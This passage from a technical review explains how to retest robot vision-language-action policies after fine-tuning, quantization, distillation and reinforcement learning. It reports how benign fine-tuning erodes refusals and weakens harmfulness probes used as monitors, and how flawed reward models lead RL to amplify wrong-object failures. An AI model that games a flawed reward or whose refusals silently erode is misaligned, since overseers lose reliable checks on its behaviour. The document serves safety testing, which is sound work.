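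Refusal training can fail once a task is under way. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, let an ordinary OpenVLA-OFT policy begin a prohibited task in simulation and then switched to a policy trained to refuse it. The original policy, left in control, finished 99.7% of the tasks. A policy trained to return to its home position, as in HazardArena, still finished 11.6%, and 4.1% of rollouts involved a physical incident such as a dropped object. Training on holding still at every stage of the task reduced completions to 1.3%, with no incidents. The team used this method only on tasks where holding still is safe, so it would not suit an arm already pressing against someone. Retesting should include some refusal tests that start halfway through a task, because people and hazards can enter a scene at any point.

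### Losing the abilities beneath the policy

Fine-tuning on robot actions alone can destroy much of what a policy's backbone learned about objects and language from its earlier training on images and text. *From Pixels to Actions* (Fan, Diao and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of training a policy called NEO-VLA. With co-training, which mixes questions about images and text into the robot data, the backbone stayed within 1.5 points of its original scores on five tests of visual understanding. With robot data alone, it could no longer produce valid text. When both versions were tested in randomized scenes on tasks they had learned in tidy simulated ones, the co-trained policy succeeded in 69.4% of trials and the action-only policy in 10.7%.

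The comparison covers one policy and one benchmark, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere. *VLA-GSE* (2026) cites supporting evidence that robot-only fine-tuning cut the POPE score of Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, from 88.87% to 0.04%. POPE asks yes-or-no questions about which objects are in a picture. A score that low probably means the model had stopped giving usable answers, though it may still have recognized the objects.

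Karne and Balaji trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell harmful from harmless instructions by the network's internal activity. They measured its performance by AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen harmful instruction higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The probe was almost perfect on the original vision-language models. After robot training, AUROC for instructions that only implied harm fell by 0.27 in OpenVLA-OFT and 0.20 in $\pi_{0.5}$. The networks may still encode the difference in a form that a simple probe cannot detect, but a monitor that relied on such a probe would have become less accurate.

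Developers can reduce the damage by freezing the backbone, blocking the action decoder's training signal from reaching it, or co-training as Fan and colleagues did. Freezing preserves the backbone's knowledge but lowers task performance, according to *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026). *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) proposes merging the weights of the fine-tuned policy with those of the original vision-language model, which requires no further training. However, the merged policy is a new version and needs the same tests.

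### Refusals in chat and vision-language models

The most detailed evidence on how fine-tuning affects refusals comes from chat models, not robots. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models using only harmless data. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. General instruction data caused most of the increase. One such dataset, Alpaca, weakened refusals in all 21 versions of the seven main models fine-tuned on it with LoRA. Maths problems and medical questions mostly left refusals intact, although maths problems raised harmful compliance in one model by 23 to 35 points.

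Developers should still run the test when the new data is narrow and technical. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in Llama-3.1-8B after fine-tuning on the same collection of maths problems that left the model's refusals intact in Cao and colleagues' study. Cao and colleagues also found that harmful compliance differed by up to 26 points when they repeated a training run with a different random seed. Developers must therefore test the checkpoint they will ship, because another checkpoint trained the same way may behave differently.

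In all 138 models, a probe fitted to the original model still separated harmful requests from harmless ones. The models retained the distinction but refused less often. In Karne and Balaji's robot policies, the distinction had become harder to detect, so a repair that works for a chat model may not be enough for a robot.

Text-only tests can miss safety problems caused by fine-tuning. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) fine-tuned a small vision-language model, Gemma3-4B, on racist answers to questions about faces. Another model then rated the harmfulness of its worst answers to unrelated questions on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 70.7 when the questions came with pictures and 41.2 when they were text alone. With the smallest LoRA update, the scores were 39.1 and 1.2, so a text-only test would have found almost nothing.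 The training data was openly harmful, unlike most robot demonstrations, but robots that run vision-language-action policies always work from images.

Most VLA policies were never trained to refuse, so fine-tuning has no refusals to erode. The chat results matter for robots that have learned to stop or hold still. None of these experiments fine-tuned such a robot on ordinary demonstrations, so the size of the risk is unknown.

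### Adding, removing and re-recording demonstrations

How much a policy forgets when it learns new tasks depends heavily on whether its training still includes data from the old ones. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) describes training $\pi_0$ and another policy, GR00T N1.5, on ten LIBERO-Object tasks, one after another. With only the newest task's data, success on earlier tasks fell by an average of 70 points for $\pi_0$ and 75 for GR00T. When training also replayed about 20% of each earlier task's data, the loss was close to zero. With 2% it was roughly 10 to 20 points across the benchmark suites, and with 0.2% the policies forgot almost everything. A few steps of fine-tuning on an old task restored skills that seemed lost, but developers have to retest the old task to find out that it needs this.

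More demonstrations of the same kind add little. Chen, Hou and colleagues recorded 400 demonstrations on a real UR5e arm in a single layout, and the resulting policy succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with objects in new positions. A policy trained on 400 demonstrations spread over four layouts succeeded in 30 of 40, and in 35 when training also matched demonstrations of the same instruction in different layouts. Success in familiar positions fell from 40 of 40 trials to 37.

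Varied data can also hurt performance. In simulation, the team added scenes mirrored front to back, which required different motions but looked much like the originals in the camera images. Success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%. Mirroring the scenes left to right, or shifting them as well, avoided this drop because the images then showed which motion was needed.

A policy can keep a skill even when further training leaves out the demonstrations for it. Liu, Wang and colleagues took policies that had already learned all ten tasks of a LIBERO suite and trained them further on every task except a prohibited one. When these policies took over partway through the prohibited task, they still completed it in 99.7% of rollouts on the Spatial suite and 100% on Object. This seems to conflict with the heavy forgetting described above, but further training on familiar tasks probably changes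 the weights much less than learning a new task does. After either kind of training, a developer has to test both the skills that should remain and those that should be gone.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of changing operators. A new operator may move faster, grip objects at different points or pause less, and a policy trained by imitation will copy those habits. The instructions and the success rate could stay the same while the arm moves faster near people or pushes harder on what it touches. A training script that recomputes the normalization statistics from the new recordings can also change the robot's speed. Until someone measures the effect directly, it makes sense to repeat the speed and force tests when the operator changes.

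### What to rerun

Developers should run any new test on both the old and updated versions, with identical settings. Otherwise, a developer who sees a hazard rate of 11% cannot know whether fine-tuning caused it or the old tests missed it. The number of trials depends on how small a change the developer needs to detect.

| Test | Signs of trouble |
|---|---|
| Every earlier task, including those absent from the new data | Success falls on a task that nobody meant to change |
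| Paired safe and unsafe scenes, with attempts and commits | Both success rates rise together, or commits far exceed completed hazards |
| Harmful instructions with harmless controls of equal length | The robot fails both, so the test says nothing about restraint |
| Familiar scenes with objects swapped or a new target named | The robot smoothly performs the old task |
| Refusals and stops begun partway through a task | The robot finishes the task or drops what it is holding |
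| Randomized scenes, and questions about images if the policy can answer in text | Success holds in familiar scenes but drops in altered ones, or the text becomes invalid |
| Tasks whose demonstrations the developer removed | The robot can still complete them |
| Peak speed and contact force | Either exceeds the level in the earlier tests |

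## Retesting after distillation, quantization or faster sampling

Unlike fine-tuning, which is meant to change what a policy does, compression is meant to keep the same behaviour while using less memory or time. How far developers can justify reusing the old test results depends on the compression method.

| Method | Should stay the same | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation: training a smaller or faster student on a teacher's outputs | The action for a given image and instruction | All the weights, fine precision, and behaviour in situations missing from the training data |
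| Quantization: storing numbers in fewer bits | The network's structure, and its weights to within a rounding error | Every action by a small amount, the largest number the software can hold, response time |
| Faster sampling: using fewer refinement steps | Every weight | The motion that results from given noise, and how much motions vary |

### What a student inherits from its teacher

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ActDistill*, made a student that skips some of its teacher's layers. A small added network scores each layer for the current image and instruction, and the student runs only the layers that score above a threshold. Leaving aside the terms that align internal features, training minimizes

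$$\|a_S - a\|^2 + \|a_S - a_T\|^2$$

where $a_S$ is the student's action, $a$ the demonstrated one and $a_T$ the teacher's. Wherever the teacher is wrong, the term containing $a_T$ pulls the student towards the same mistake.

In 20 trials of each of four tasks on a real arm, the student matched its OpenVLA teacher's average success of 62.5% and cut average inference time from 10.2 to 6.3 seconds. Across the experiments, most of its failures either repeated the teacher's errors, such as leaving an object slightly outside its container, or came from a lack of precision. In the imprecise cases, the student went to the right place, but a shallow grasp let the object slip or a drawer stopped just short of closed. It rarely went for the wrong object. This analysis is qualitative, but it suggests testing a student first on its teacher's known failures and on tasks with tight tolerances.

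The threshold for skipping layers also affects success rates, and the effect varies by task. When Ye and colleagues raised it from 0.4 to 0.7 in simulation, the success rate fell by 1.3 points for picking up a can and by 5.2 points for putting an apple in a drawer. The manifest should therefore record the threshold.

A student policy may not inherit its teacher's good behaviour. If the teacher has learned to hold still near a hand, but the distillation data contain no hands, the student gets no examples of that behaviour. The hazard tests therefore need repeating on the student even when the teacher passed them.

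A policy trained by imitation can also fail when every recorded run is a success. In *Beyond Policy Patches*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small specialist network for only the final, delicate phase of fitting a peg. The robot succeeded in every trial when the specialist handled that phase and $\pi_{0.5}$ did the rest of the task. To get a single policy, the team fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ on ten of these runs, and the success rate fell to 60% (18 of 30 trials).

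The team found two likely reasons. The student copied the specialist's jitter along with its useful corrections. Its own small errors also led it into states that the ten runs did not cover, so it had no example of how to recover. The team then varied the training to see what would help. Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, measures how rough the motion was in successful trials.

| Training for the two-armed peg task | Success in 30 trials | Mean jerk (m/s³) |
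|---|---|---|
| The specialist's recorded actions | 60.0% | 11.1 |
| One new specialist action for each recorded state | 66.7% | 9.2 |
| Eight new actions, weighted equally | 76.7% | 7.3 |
| Eight new actions, weighted by predicted value | 90.0% | 6.7 |
| The same, plus ten of the student's own runs | 100% | 6.5 |

In the last row, the specialist supplied the correct actions for states the student had reached. Using ten more specialist runs instead of the student's own left success at 90%. In the same comparison on a table-clearing task, success was 80% with the extra specialist runs and 100% with the student's own. A low error on the teacher's recorded states is therefore weak evidence that a student will perform well. Testers need to have the student run the task by itself and measure its motion as well as its success, because a jittery arm can still finish the task.

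### What rounding does to success

Quantization moves each weight $w$ to the nearest point on a coarse grid:

$$\hat{w} = s\,\mathrm{round}(w/s)$$

Each group of weights, often 32 or 128, shares one spacing $s$ between allowed values. Four bits allow 16 values, so if the weights in a group run from −0.8 to 0.7, the spacing is 0.1 and a weight of 0.234 rounds to 0.2. Some methods also round the activations, the values passed from one layer to the next. Plain rounding needs no data, but calibrated methods such as AWQ and GPTQ use sample inputs to reduce the effect of rounding errors.

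Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin (2026), in *LoopQ*, compared these methods in more than 180,000 simulated episodes. Within each comparison they kept the checkpoint, the choice of layers and the engine (the software that runs the network) the same. On LIBERO-plus they also ran the original and quantized policies on exactly the same altered tasks. If the quantized policy fails $r$ of $n$ tasks that the original completed, and completes $g$ that the original failed, the change in success is

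$$\frac{g-r}{n}$$

Tasks that both versions fail cancel out, so the original's own weaknesses do not count against quantization. The $r$ tasks are the regressions.

The table shows percentage-point changes for 4-bit weights. ActQuant and QuantVLA are methods designed for VLA policies. UniVLA is a policy that produces actions token by token.

| Policy | Method | LIBERO | LIBERO-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
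| $\pi_{0.5}$ | Plain rounding | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | ActQuant | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| GR00T N1.5 | Plain rounding | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | QuantVLA | −0.2 | −4.2 |
| UniVLA | Plain rounding | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| UniVLA | AWQ | −0.7 | −4.3 |

None of the LIBERO changes is statistically significant. Across the study, configurations with no significant loss on LIBERO lost 1.5 to 4.3 points on LIBERO-plus. QuantVLA lowered GR00T's success rate by 12.3 points on the altered Goal tasks, but did not lower it on Spatial or Long. It also did not lower success on the mildest alterations, but on the most severe ones success fell from 56.2% to 43.8%. This is plausibly because a small error makes no difference when one action is much more likely than the others, but can change which action the policy selects when several are about equally likely.

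Comparing actions on recorded images did not predict how quantization affected success rates. For $\pi_{0.5}$, the average action error of plain rounding, AWQ and GPTQ ranged from 0.2% to 3.6%, yet their success rates were about the same. ActQuant's error was 3.3%, against AWQ's 3.6%, but its success rate on LIBERO-plus fell 2.3 points while AWQ's barely fell. Comparing actions can still catch installation mistakes, but it cannot replace rollouts unless a statistical bound relates the size of the difference to the chance of failure.

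It also gave no warning of a crash. With AWQ, one camera frame produced an activation too large for the 16-bit number format, and the overflow crashed the server running $\pi_{0.5}$. The 68 episodes left in that run counted as failures, which lowered the Goal score to 84.4%, although the policy had succeeded in 97.7% of the episodes it ran. The same frame caused a failure in every software version that used AWQ, but not with any other method. On a real robot, such a crash would leave the arm without new commands mid-motion, so developers need to know what the controller does when commands stop.

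Quantizing a policy often means moving it to another inference engine, and that move can itself hurt performance. Bukhari and colleagues ran the same unquantized 16-bit file of $\pi_{0.5}$ on two engines. The scores were about equal on LIBERO but 3.7 points apart on LIBERO-plus. One engine reused the same random noise at every call, which seemed to account for about half the gap.

A smaller policy does not always respond faster. Four-bit weights cut peak memory by a factor of two to three, but on a data-centre H100 card every quantized version of $\pi_{0.5}$ was slower than the original. On a smaller L4 card, some 4-bit versions were faster than the originals, by 4 to 7% for $\pi_{0.5}$ and 9 to 14% for OpenVLA-OFT. On the Jetson AGX Thor, a computer built for robots, every 4-bit version was slower, and calls to the policy took up to 1.9 times as long. Slower calls delay the robot's response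 to a hand in its path.

### Small layers and combined effects

Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *VLAQuantBench*, used plain rounding for most of their 94,574 simulated episodes and varied which layers they rounded and how coarsely. Some of their results look much worse than those in LoopQ. When they quantized all of OpenVLA-OFT to 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, success on the Object suite fell from 97.5% to 2.5%. The drop was largely due to one output layer, which has 28,672 of the network's 7.4 billion parameters. When they left that layer at its original precision, success was within 2.5 points of the original on all four suites. Bukhari and colleagues quantized only the vision and language backbone, which probably explains much of the difference from LoopQ's results.

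Testing layers separately can miss losses that appear only when they are rounded together. When Xu and colleagues rounded weights and activations to 4 bits in $\pi_{0.5}$'s action decoder, success fell by 1.0 point with one group of layers rounded, 5.5 points with another, and 97.5 points with both. Rounding more layers sometimes helped. Success rose from 7.0% with 126 layers rounded to 70.5% with all 167. A short calibration on two episodes nearly removed these losses, but the same recipe reduced success from 61.0% to 10.5% when applied to the whole of $\pi_0$. A recipe's safety on one policy is therefore not evidence that it is safe on another, and the test has to cover the complete combination that will ship.

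Simulation results predicted performance on the physical robot poorly. In LIBERO, $\pi_{0.5}$ did as well with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations as it did unquantized. The team then fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ and OpenVLA-OFT for a real Franka arm and ran 50 rollouts per condition on two tasks. With 4-bit weights, also quantizing the activations to 8 bits lowered the success rate by a further 18 to 40 percentage points. With 8-bit weights, the success rate stayed within 6 points of the original whether or not the activations were also quantized. The real-robot policies differed from the simulated ones in training and tasks, so the gap between the simulated and real results has more than one possible cause. Still, a developer who relied on LIBERO would have deployed a much worse policy.

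Some errors in quantization code can't be detected from a policy's score. In early runs, Xu and colleagues omitted the code that rounds activations in OpenVLA-OFT's action decoder, which made the policy look far more tolerant of rounding than it was. Bukhari and colleagues found that QuantVLA's released code fixes its activation scales after the first request it receives, so two robots with identical files could run with different scales.

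### One refinement step instead of ten

A flow-matching decoder usually takes several small steps from noise to a motion. With a single step, it computes the direction once, at the starting noise $\epsilon$, and jumps:

$$A = \epsilon + v(\epsilon, o)$$

The starting noise carries no information about the demonstrated motion, so the best-fitting direction given earlier reduces to the average demonstration for the observation $o$, minus the noise:

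$$v^{*}(\epsilon, o) = \mathbb{E}[A \mid o] - \epsilon$$

Substituting this into the jump gives $A = \mathbb{E}[A \mid o]$ whatever the noise, so a perfectly trained decoder would always produce the average demonstrated motion. This is fine if the demonstrations agree, but if half of them pass a vase on the left and half on the right, the average path would hit the vase. Chen, Ma and Zhao (2026), in *Mean-Flow based One-Step Vision-Language-Action*, cite this drift towards the average as a reason to train one-step policies differently.

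In practice the harm is smaller than the formula suggests. In *When One Step Is Enough*, Sujit, Nunziante and colleagues (2026) compared one step with the usual four to ten for six VLA policies and a smaller baseline. They made 36 comparisons in simulation with matched starting conditions, each for one policy on one benchmark score. They called two settings equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lay entirely within ±3 percentage points. This standard is stricter than finding no significant difference, which can happen just because a test is small.

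| Result | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Equivalent | 23 |
| Several steps better | 4 |
| One step better | 2 |
| Inconclusive | 7 |

Most of the exceptions were smaller policies on long tasks. FLOWER, with 947 million parameters, fell from 72.0% to 59.3% on the long LIBERO-plus tasks. Its gap on standard LIBERO disappeared when the team trained it for longer, so equivalence can differ between checkpoints of the same design. Hammele and colleagues found that one step did as well as 20 for their fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$, which fits this pattern.

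On a real Franka arm, with 100 trials per task, $\pi_{0.5}$ averaged 79.0% success with ten sampling steps and 78.5% with one. But success at closing an oven fell from 87% to 74%, a statistically significant drop that the average doesn't show. Success at opening the oven rose from 63% to 73%, though this may be due to chance.

Using fewer sampling steps reduced the variety of successful routes more than the success rate. Sujit and colleagues also used a task with 24 valid routes to success. $\pi_{0.5}$ used 19 of them with ten steps and 8 with one step, at a similar success rate. Three other policies settled on a single route and still succeeded at least 99.5% of the time. The choice of route matters for a safety test because an old collision count averages over the routes the robot used to take. If the faster version now favours the route nearest a person, the count is out of date even though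 success is unchanged. Less variety may also leave a robot repeating a failed grasp. Bukhari and colleagues suggest this as one reason why $\pi_{0.5}$ lost 1.8 points on LIBERO-plus when they fixed its noise.

Developers can also train a decoder to generate actions in one step. *Stochastic Self-Distillation for Flow-Based Vision-Language-Action Models* (Guo, Russo and colleagues, 2026) distilled $\pi_{0.5}$'s decoder into a one-step version, which cut the decoder's time per chunk from 58.4 to 7.6 milliseconds. On LIBERO, a well-trained checkpoint dropped only from 96.85% to 96.55%, while one trained on only a few demonstrations fell from 77.1% to 68.6%. Without distillation, the weaker checkpoint scored only 40.55% in one step, which is further evidence that a policy needs enough training before one-step decoding works well.

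In this case, the sampled actions became more varied. The method adds its own random noise during generation, and the student scored 18.2, against 3.2 for the original ten-step decoder, on one measure of how many independent ways the sampled actions differ. A faster sampler can therefore narrow or widen the spread of motions, and any confidence score that relies on varied samples needs rechecking in either case.

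### When a compressed policy counts as equivalent

There is a good case for not fully retesting some compressed policies. Bukhari and colleagues tested four policies with 8-bit weights and plain rounding, and none showed a measurable loss, even on LIBERO-plus. Large, well-trained policies mostly did as well with one refinement step as with several. Some disagreement between two versions is also unavoidable. When the team ran identical files on three kinds of processor, the outcomes matched in only 90 to 99% of episodes, so a changed outcome alone is not enough reason to treat a compressed version as a new policy.

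The claim still needs evidence from the compressed version. The developer should set the acceptable difference before the test, run both versions from the same starting states, include altered scenes, and report each task separately. The test must also include enough episodes to detect that difference. QuantVLA reports a gain of 1.5 points from 200 episodes, but a test of that size can reliably detect only differences above 9.4 points. Bukhari and colleagues ran 2,000 episodes, enough to detect a difference of 1.6 points, and measured a loss of 0.2 points.

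Such a test supports little beyond equivalence in task success. A margin of three percentage points may be acceptable for dropped cans, but the same margin for collisions would allow a policy that hits something in 3% of rollouts when the original did so in 1%. Rare hazards need a much smaller margin or a safeguard outside the policy.

Rounding to 8 bits starts from the tested weights and has a good record, so a paired test may be enough to justify keeping the old task results. A distilled student has new weights and can behave differently wherever its training data were sparse, so it is safer to treat it as a new policy and run the full set of tests used after fine-tuning.

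### Retest list

- **Configuration:** Confirm which layers and activations the software really rounds, how many refinement steps it takes, how it draws noise and which engine it uses. Record all of it in the manifest.
- **Task success:** Run the old and new versions on the same standard and altered scenes. Read through the regressions, starting with long tasks and tight tolerances.
- **Hazards and refusals:** Repeat the paired safe and unsafe scenes and the stops begun partway through a task. For a student, add every known failure of the teacher.
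- **Recovery:** Let a distilled student run alone from slightly disturbed positions that its training data did not cover.
- **Motion:** Measure jerk, peak speed and contact force, including in failed rollouts.
- **Variety:** Repeat rollouts from one starting state and compare the routes. If they have changed, repeat the collision tests.
- **Response time:** Time the slowest calls as well as the typical ones, on the computer that will ship with the robot.
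- **Crashes:** Check for numerical overflow over long runs, then stop the policy server during a motion and see what the arm does.

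## Retesting after reinforcement learning, preference training or a new reward model

Reinforcement learning, unlike compression, is meant to change how often a policy produces each behaviour. If the reward gives high scores to certain mistakes as well as to successes, those mistakes can become more frequent while the success rate rises.

### How a reward changes the mix of outcomes

Developers often add a penalty that limits how far training can move the policy. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they separate. Training then looks for the distribution $p$ over rollouts $\tau$ that maximizes

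$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[r(\tau)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{old}})$$

where $r(\tau)$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution:

$$p_{\text{new}}(\tau) \propto p_{\text{old}}(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

Each rollout's old probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. In the invented example below, $\beta$ is 0.5 and all rollouts with the same outcome earn the same reward. Dividing each product by the sum of the products, 2.50, gives each outcome's new share.

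| Outcome | Old share | Reward | $e^{r/\beta}$ | Old share × factor | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.80 | 4.95 | 0.84 | 34% |
| Wrong object | 14% | 0.75 | 4.48 | 0.63 | 25% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.20 | 1.49 | 1.03 | 41% |

The success rate doubles, but the robot now acts on the wrong object in a quarter of its attempts, even though the reward ranks success highest. Wrong-object failures score far above the average reward of 0.38, so they become more common and low-scoring failures become rarer. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else, success would rise to 60% and wrong-object failures would fall to 7%.

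When training is weak, meaning that $\beta$ is large, an outcome $c$ becomes more frequent exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid c] > \mathbb{E}[r]$$

Actual training rarely reaches the exact solution and can produce motions that the old policy never made. The formula therefore predicts the direction of a change more reliably than its size.

### Learned reward models

In simulation, a program can check whether a drawer is open, but on a real robot, a person or a learned model has to judge the attempt from camera images. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained one model to estimate progress, one to decide whether the task is complete, and one to pick which of two moments is closer to the goal. They labelled progress by each frame's position in a successful recording, so a frame 70% of the way through counts as 70% progress. The progress model's estimate fell within 20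 percentage points of that label on about half the test frames.

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trained models to score a whole attempt from 1 to 5. Robot datasets contain few failures, so the team made some by cutting successful videos short or pairing them with instructions they do not fulfil. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on more than a million recordings to estimate progress and the probability of success at each frame. The model also learned to compare pairs of videos, including pairs in which one shows the wrong task.

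In three simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues found that more accurate reward models produced more successful policies, with a correlation of 0.83. They concluded that accuracy on held-out recordings predicts the results of reinforcement learning well. However, they measured those results only by task success.

Liang and colleagues compared two reward models, Robometer and RoboReward, on a real arm running $\pi_0$. In 20 trials per policy, success on one task rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave the top score when the arm picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. The training method, DSRL, keeps $\pi_0$'s weights fixed and learns which noise to feed its decoder. The checkpoint hash therefore stays the same when the behaviour changes, so the manifest needs a separate entry for the learned noise policy.

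### More successes and more wrong drawers

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that Robometer can have the same fault and that a rising success rate can hide it. In their main task, a robot has to open a cabinet's middle drawer by at least 54 mm. They counted a wrong-object failure when the robot did not do this and instead pulled the upper drawer, which starts partly open, more than 20 mm further. They read these outcomes from the simulator's internal state, which the reward model does not receive.

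The experiments used diffusion policies built for a single task, not VLA policies, so that each training run could be repeated independently. Each run had 40 rounds of 126 rollouts, and each trained policy was tested on 512 simulated episodes. A control experiment trained the same starting policy on the simulator's own measure of task completion. Some of the policies then ran on a real Franka arm without further training, with 120 trials for each row of the table.

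| Reward used in training | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | not run | not run |
| Simulator's completion signal | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Re-rendered Robometer | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

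Training with Robometer raised success in simulation by 10.2 points and wrong-object failures by 10.9, with increases in both in all five runs. The completion signal raised success at least as much without clearly changing wrong-object failures. Since only the reward differed, the reward model must have caused the increase in wrong-object failures. On the real arm, wrong-object failures were 14.2 points higher with Robometer than with the control, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points. The size of the effect on hardware is uncertain, but its direction matches the simulation.

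Even these counts miss some unwanted behaviour, because a rollout counts as a success if the robot opens both drawers. After Robometer training, the share of all rollouts in which the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm rose by 15.7 percentage points, compared with 5.0 for the control.

A developer who compared the old and new versions in pairs but counted only regressions would miss the new wrong-object failures. In a second drawer layout, the team compared rollouts from the same starting states before and after Robometer training. Across five runs, 302 ordinary failures became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. None of those 189 counts as a regression, because the old policy had also failed from the same starting states.

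### Why good accuracy hid the fault

Robometer had passed the usual accuracy check. Its AUROC for separating successes from failures was 0.850 on the starting policy's rollouts, but only 0.539, little better than guessing, for separating successes from wrong-object failures. The overall figure is a weighted average:

$$A_{\text{all}} = \lambda A_{\text{wrong}} + (1-\lambda) A_{\text{other}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object, about 0.17. The other failures made up the remaining 83%, so the AUROC against them, about 0.91, dominated the average. Even if Robometer had ranked every wrong-object failure above every success, its overall AUROC would still have been about 0.76.

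Robometer gave successful rollouts an average score of 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61, compared with an average of 0.32 across all rollouts. It detected that a drawer was opening but not whether it was the drawer the instruction meant. When the team changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to rollouts that opened the middle one.

Lee and colleagues' correlation can still hold, because Robometer training did raise success. But higher success is not evidence that the remaining failures are the same as before.

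### Checking a reward before training

The growth rule needs only rollouts from the current policy, so Luo and colleagues turned it into a check that developers can run before training:

1. Run the current policy once on the episodes that the final test will use.
2. Label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, using the simulator's state or by watching the videos.
3. Score every rollout with the proposed reward.
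4. Compare the average reward of wrong-object failures with that of the rollouts they could replace. If it is higher, expect training to make them more frequent.

The right comparison group depends on the task. In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other rollout, so the comparison group is all rollouts. In another task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block while ignoring a decoy cube. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy mainly replaced stacking the target, and the right comparison group was the successes.

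The team predicted the result for three arrangements of the cubes before training on Robometer's scores. Stacks of the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69% in the arrangement that the check flagged and fell from 18% to zero in the other two. The check was right in all nine of the team's main studies, and the team made seven of those predictions before training. The check needs 120 to 512 rollouts, compared with 5,040 for one training run.

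These results also help explain why Liang and colleagues saw Robometer training steer $\pi_0$ away from wrong objects. The same reward model can remove a mistake in one scene and amplify it in another, so developers have to repeat the check for each combination of reward, starting policy and scene. Nobody has yet tested the check on a VLA policy, but the formula does not depend on the type of network. The check should also apply to other outcomes, such as brushing against a person's arm, if developers name the outcome in advance and the current policy's rollouts include examples of it.

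A stronger penalty can slow the harm from a bad reward but does not fix the reward. In the drawer task, wrong-object failures increased at every checkpoint as the policy moved away from its starting point, so gentler training only delayed them. Very strong training can be worse, because the highest-scoring rollouts then have the most influence. In two runs of a simpler set-up, wrong-object failures came to dominate and the success rate fell.

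The team removed the increase in both tasks by changing the reward, without using any human labels. After each simulated rollout, they copied the final state, returned every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, rendered the images again and scored them with Robometer. A robot that had opened only the upper drawer then appeared to have done nothing. Giving zero reward whenever an unnamed object moved did not work in the drawer task, because successful rollouts also nudged the other drawers.

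Re-rendering needs a simulator, so it cannot correct a reward during training on a real arm. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) proposes using three to ten demonstrations to reword the instructions given to a vision-language reward model so that it counts fewer failures as successes. Rewording changes the model's scores even though its weights stay the same, so the model needs checking again before training.

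### Narrower behaviour and lost tasks

A policy can earn a good reward and still lose other behaviour. In *ExToken*, Kong, Qing and colleagues (2026) trained OpenVLA-OFT by reinforcement learning on LIBERO-Object and found that its rollouts became steadily more similar to each other throughout training, while success levelled off early. Variety also mattered for learning, since training on the 512 most varied of 1,024 rollouts worked as well as training on all of them, and much better than training on 512 ordinary ones.

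Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Ways to Succeed*, found the same overall narrowing in $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$, but successful rollouts became more varied. During that training, $\pi_0$ improved from 41% success to 75%, and $\pi_{0.5}$ from 52% to 77%. The overall narrowing plausibly occurred because the many different ways of failing became rarer. Either change in variety can make an old collision count out of date, as faster sampling can.

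A policy can completely lose the ability to do some tasks during reinforcement learning. In *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning*, Yardımcı and Çoğurcu (2026) trained SmolVLA on seven long LIBERO tasks at once. Reinforcement learning needs some randomness to discover better actions, so they added noise to each refinement step of the decoder. They compared a fixed amount of noise, an amount learned by a small network, and a controller that reduced the noise in familiar situations where predicted performance was high. They counted a task as collapsed if its success rate fell below half its starting value. Average success before reinforcement learning was 64.8%.

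| Noise | Average success in three runs | Collapsed tasks, out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 31.6%, 47.2%, 51.0% | 4, 1, 0 |
| Learned | 31.7%, 16.9%, 26.2% | 4, 6, 5 |
| Controller | 58.5%, 56.4%, 58.9% | 0, 0, 0 |

None of the methods beat the starting policy, and a tester would have seen the problem in the falling averages. In a more successful run, the average could rise even if the policy stopped completing one of the tasks. For example, if success on one of seven tasks fell from 65% to zero and each of the other six gained 11 points, the average would be slightly higher than before. Such a loss may also be hard to reverse, because a policy earns no reward for a task it never completes.

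The fixed-noise runs differed only in their random seed, but the number of tasks that collapsed ranged from zero to four out of seven. Number format can matter too. With weights stored in 16 bits, 96% of the decoder's values did not change over three rounds of training, which is consistent with updates too small to survive rounding. With an added 32-bit copy of the weights, which preserves small updates, all seven tasks collapsed with fixed noise and three with the controller. This was only one run per method, but it suggests that a routine change to training software can make a mild update destructive.

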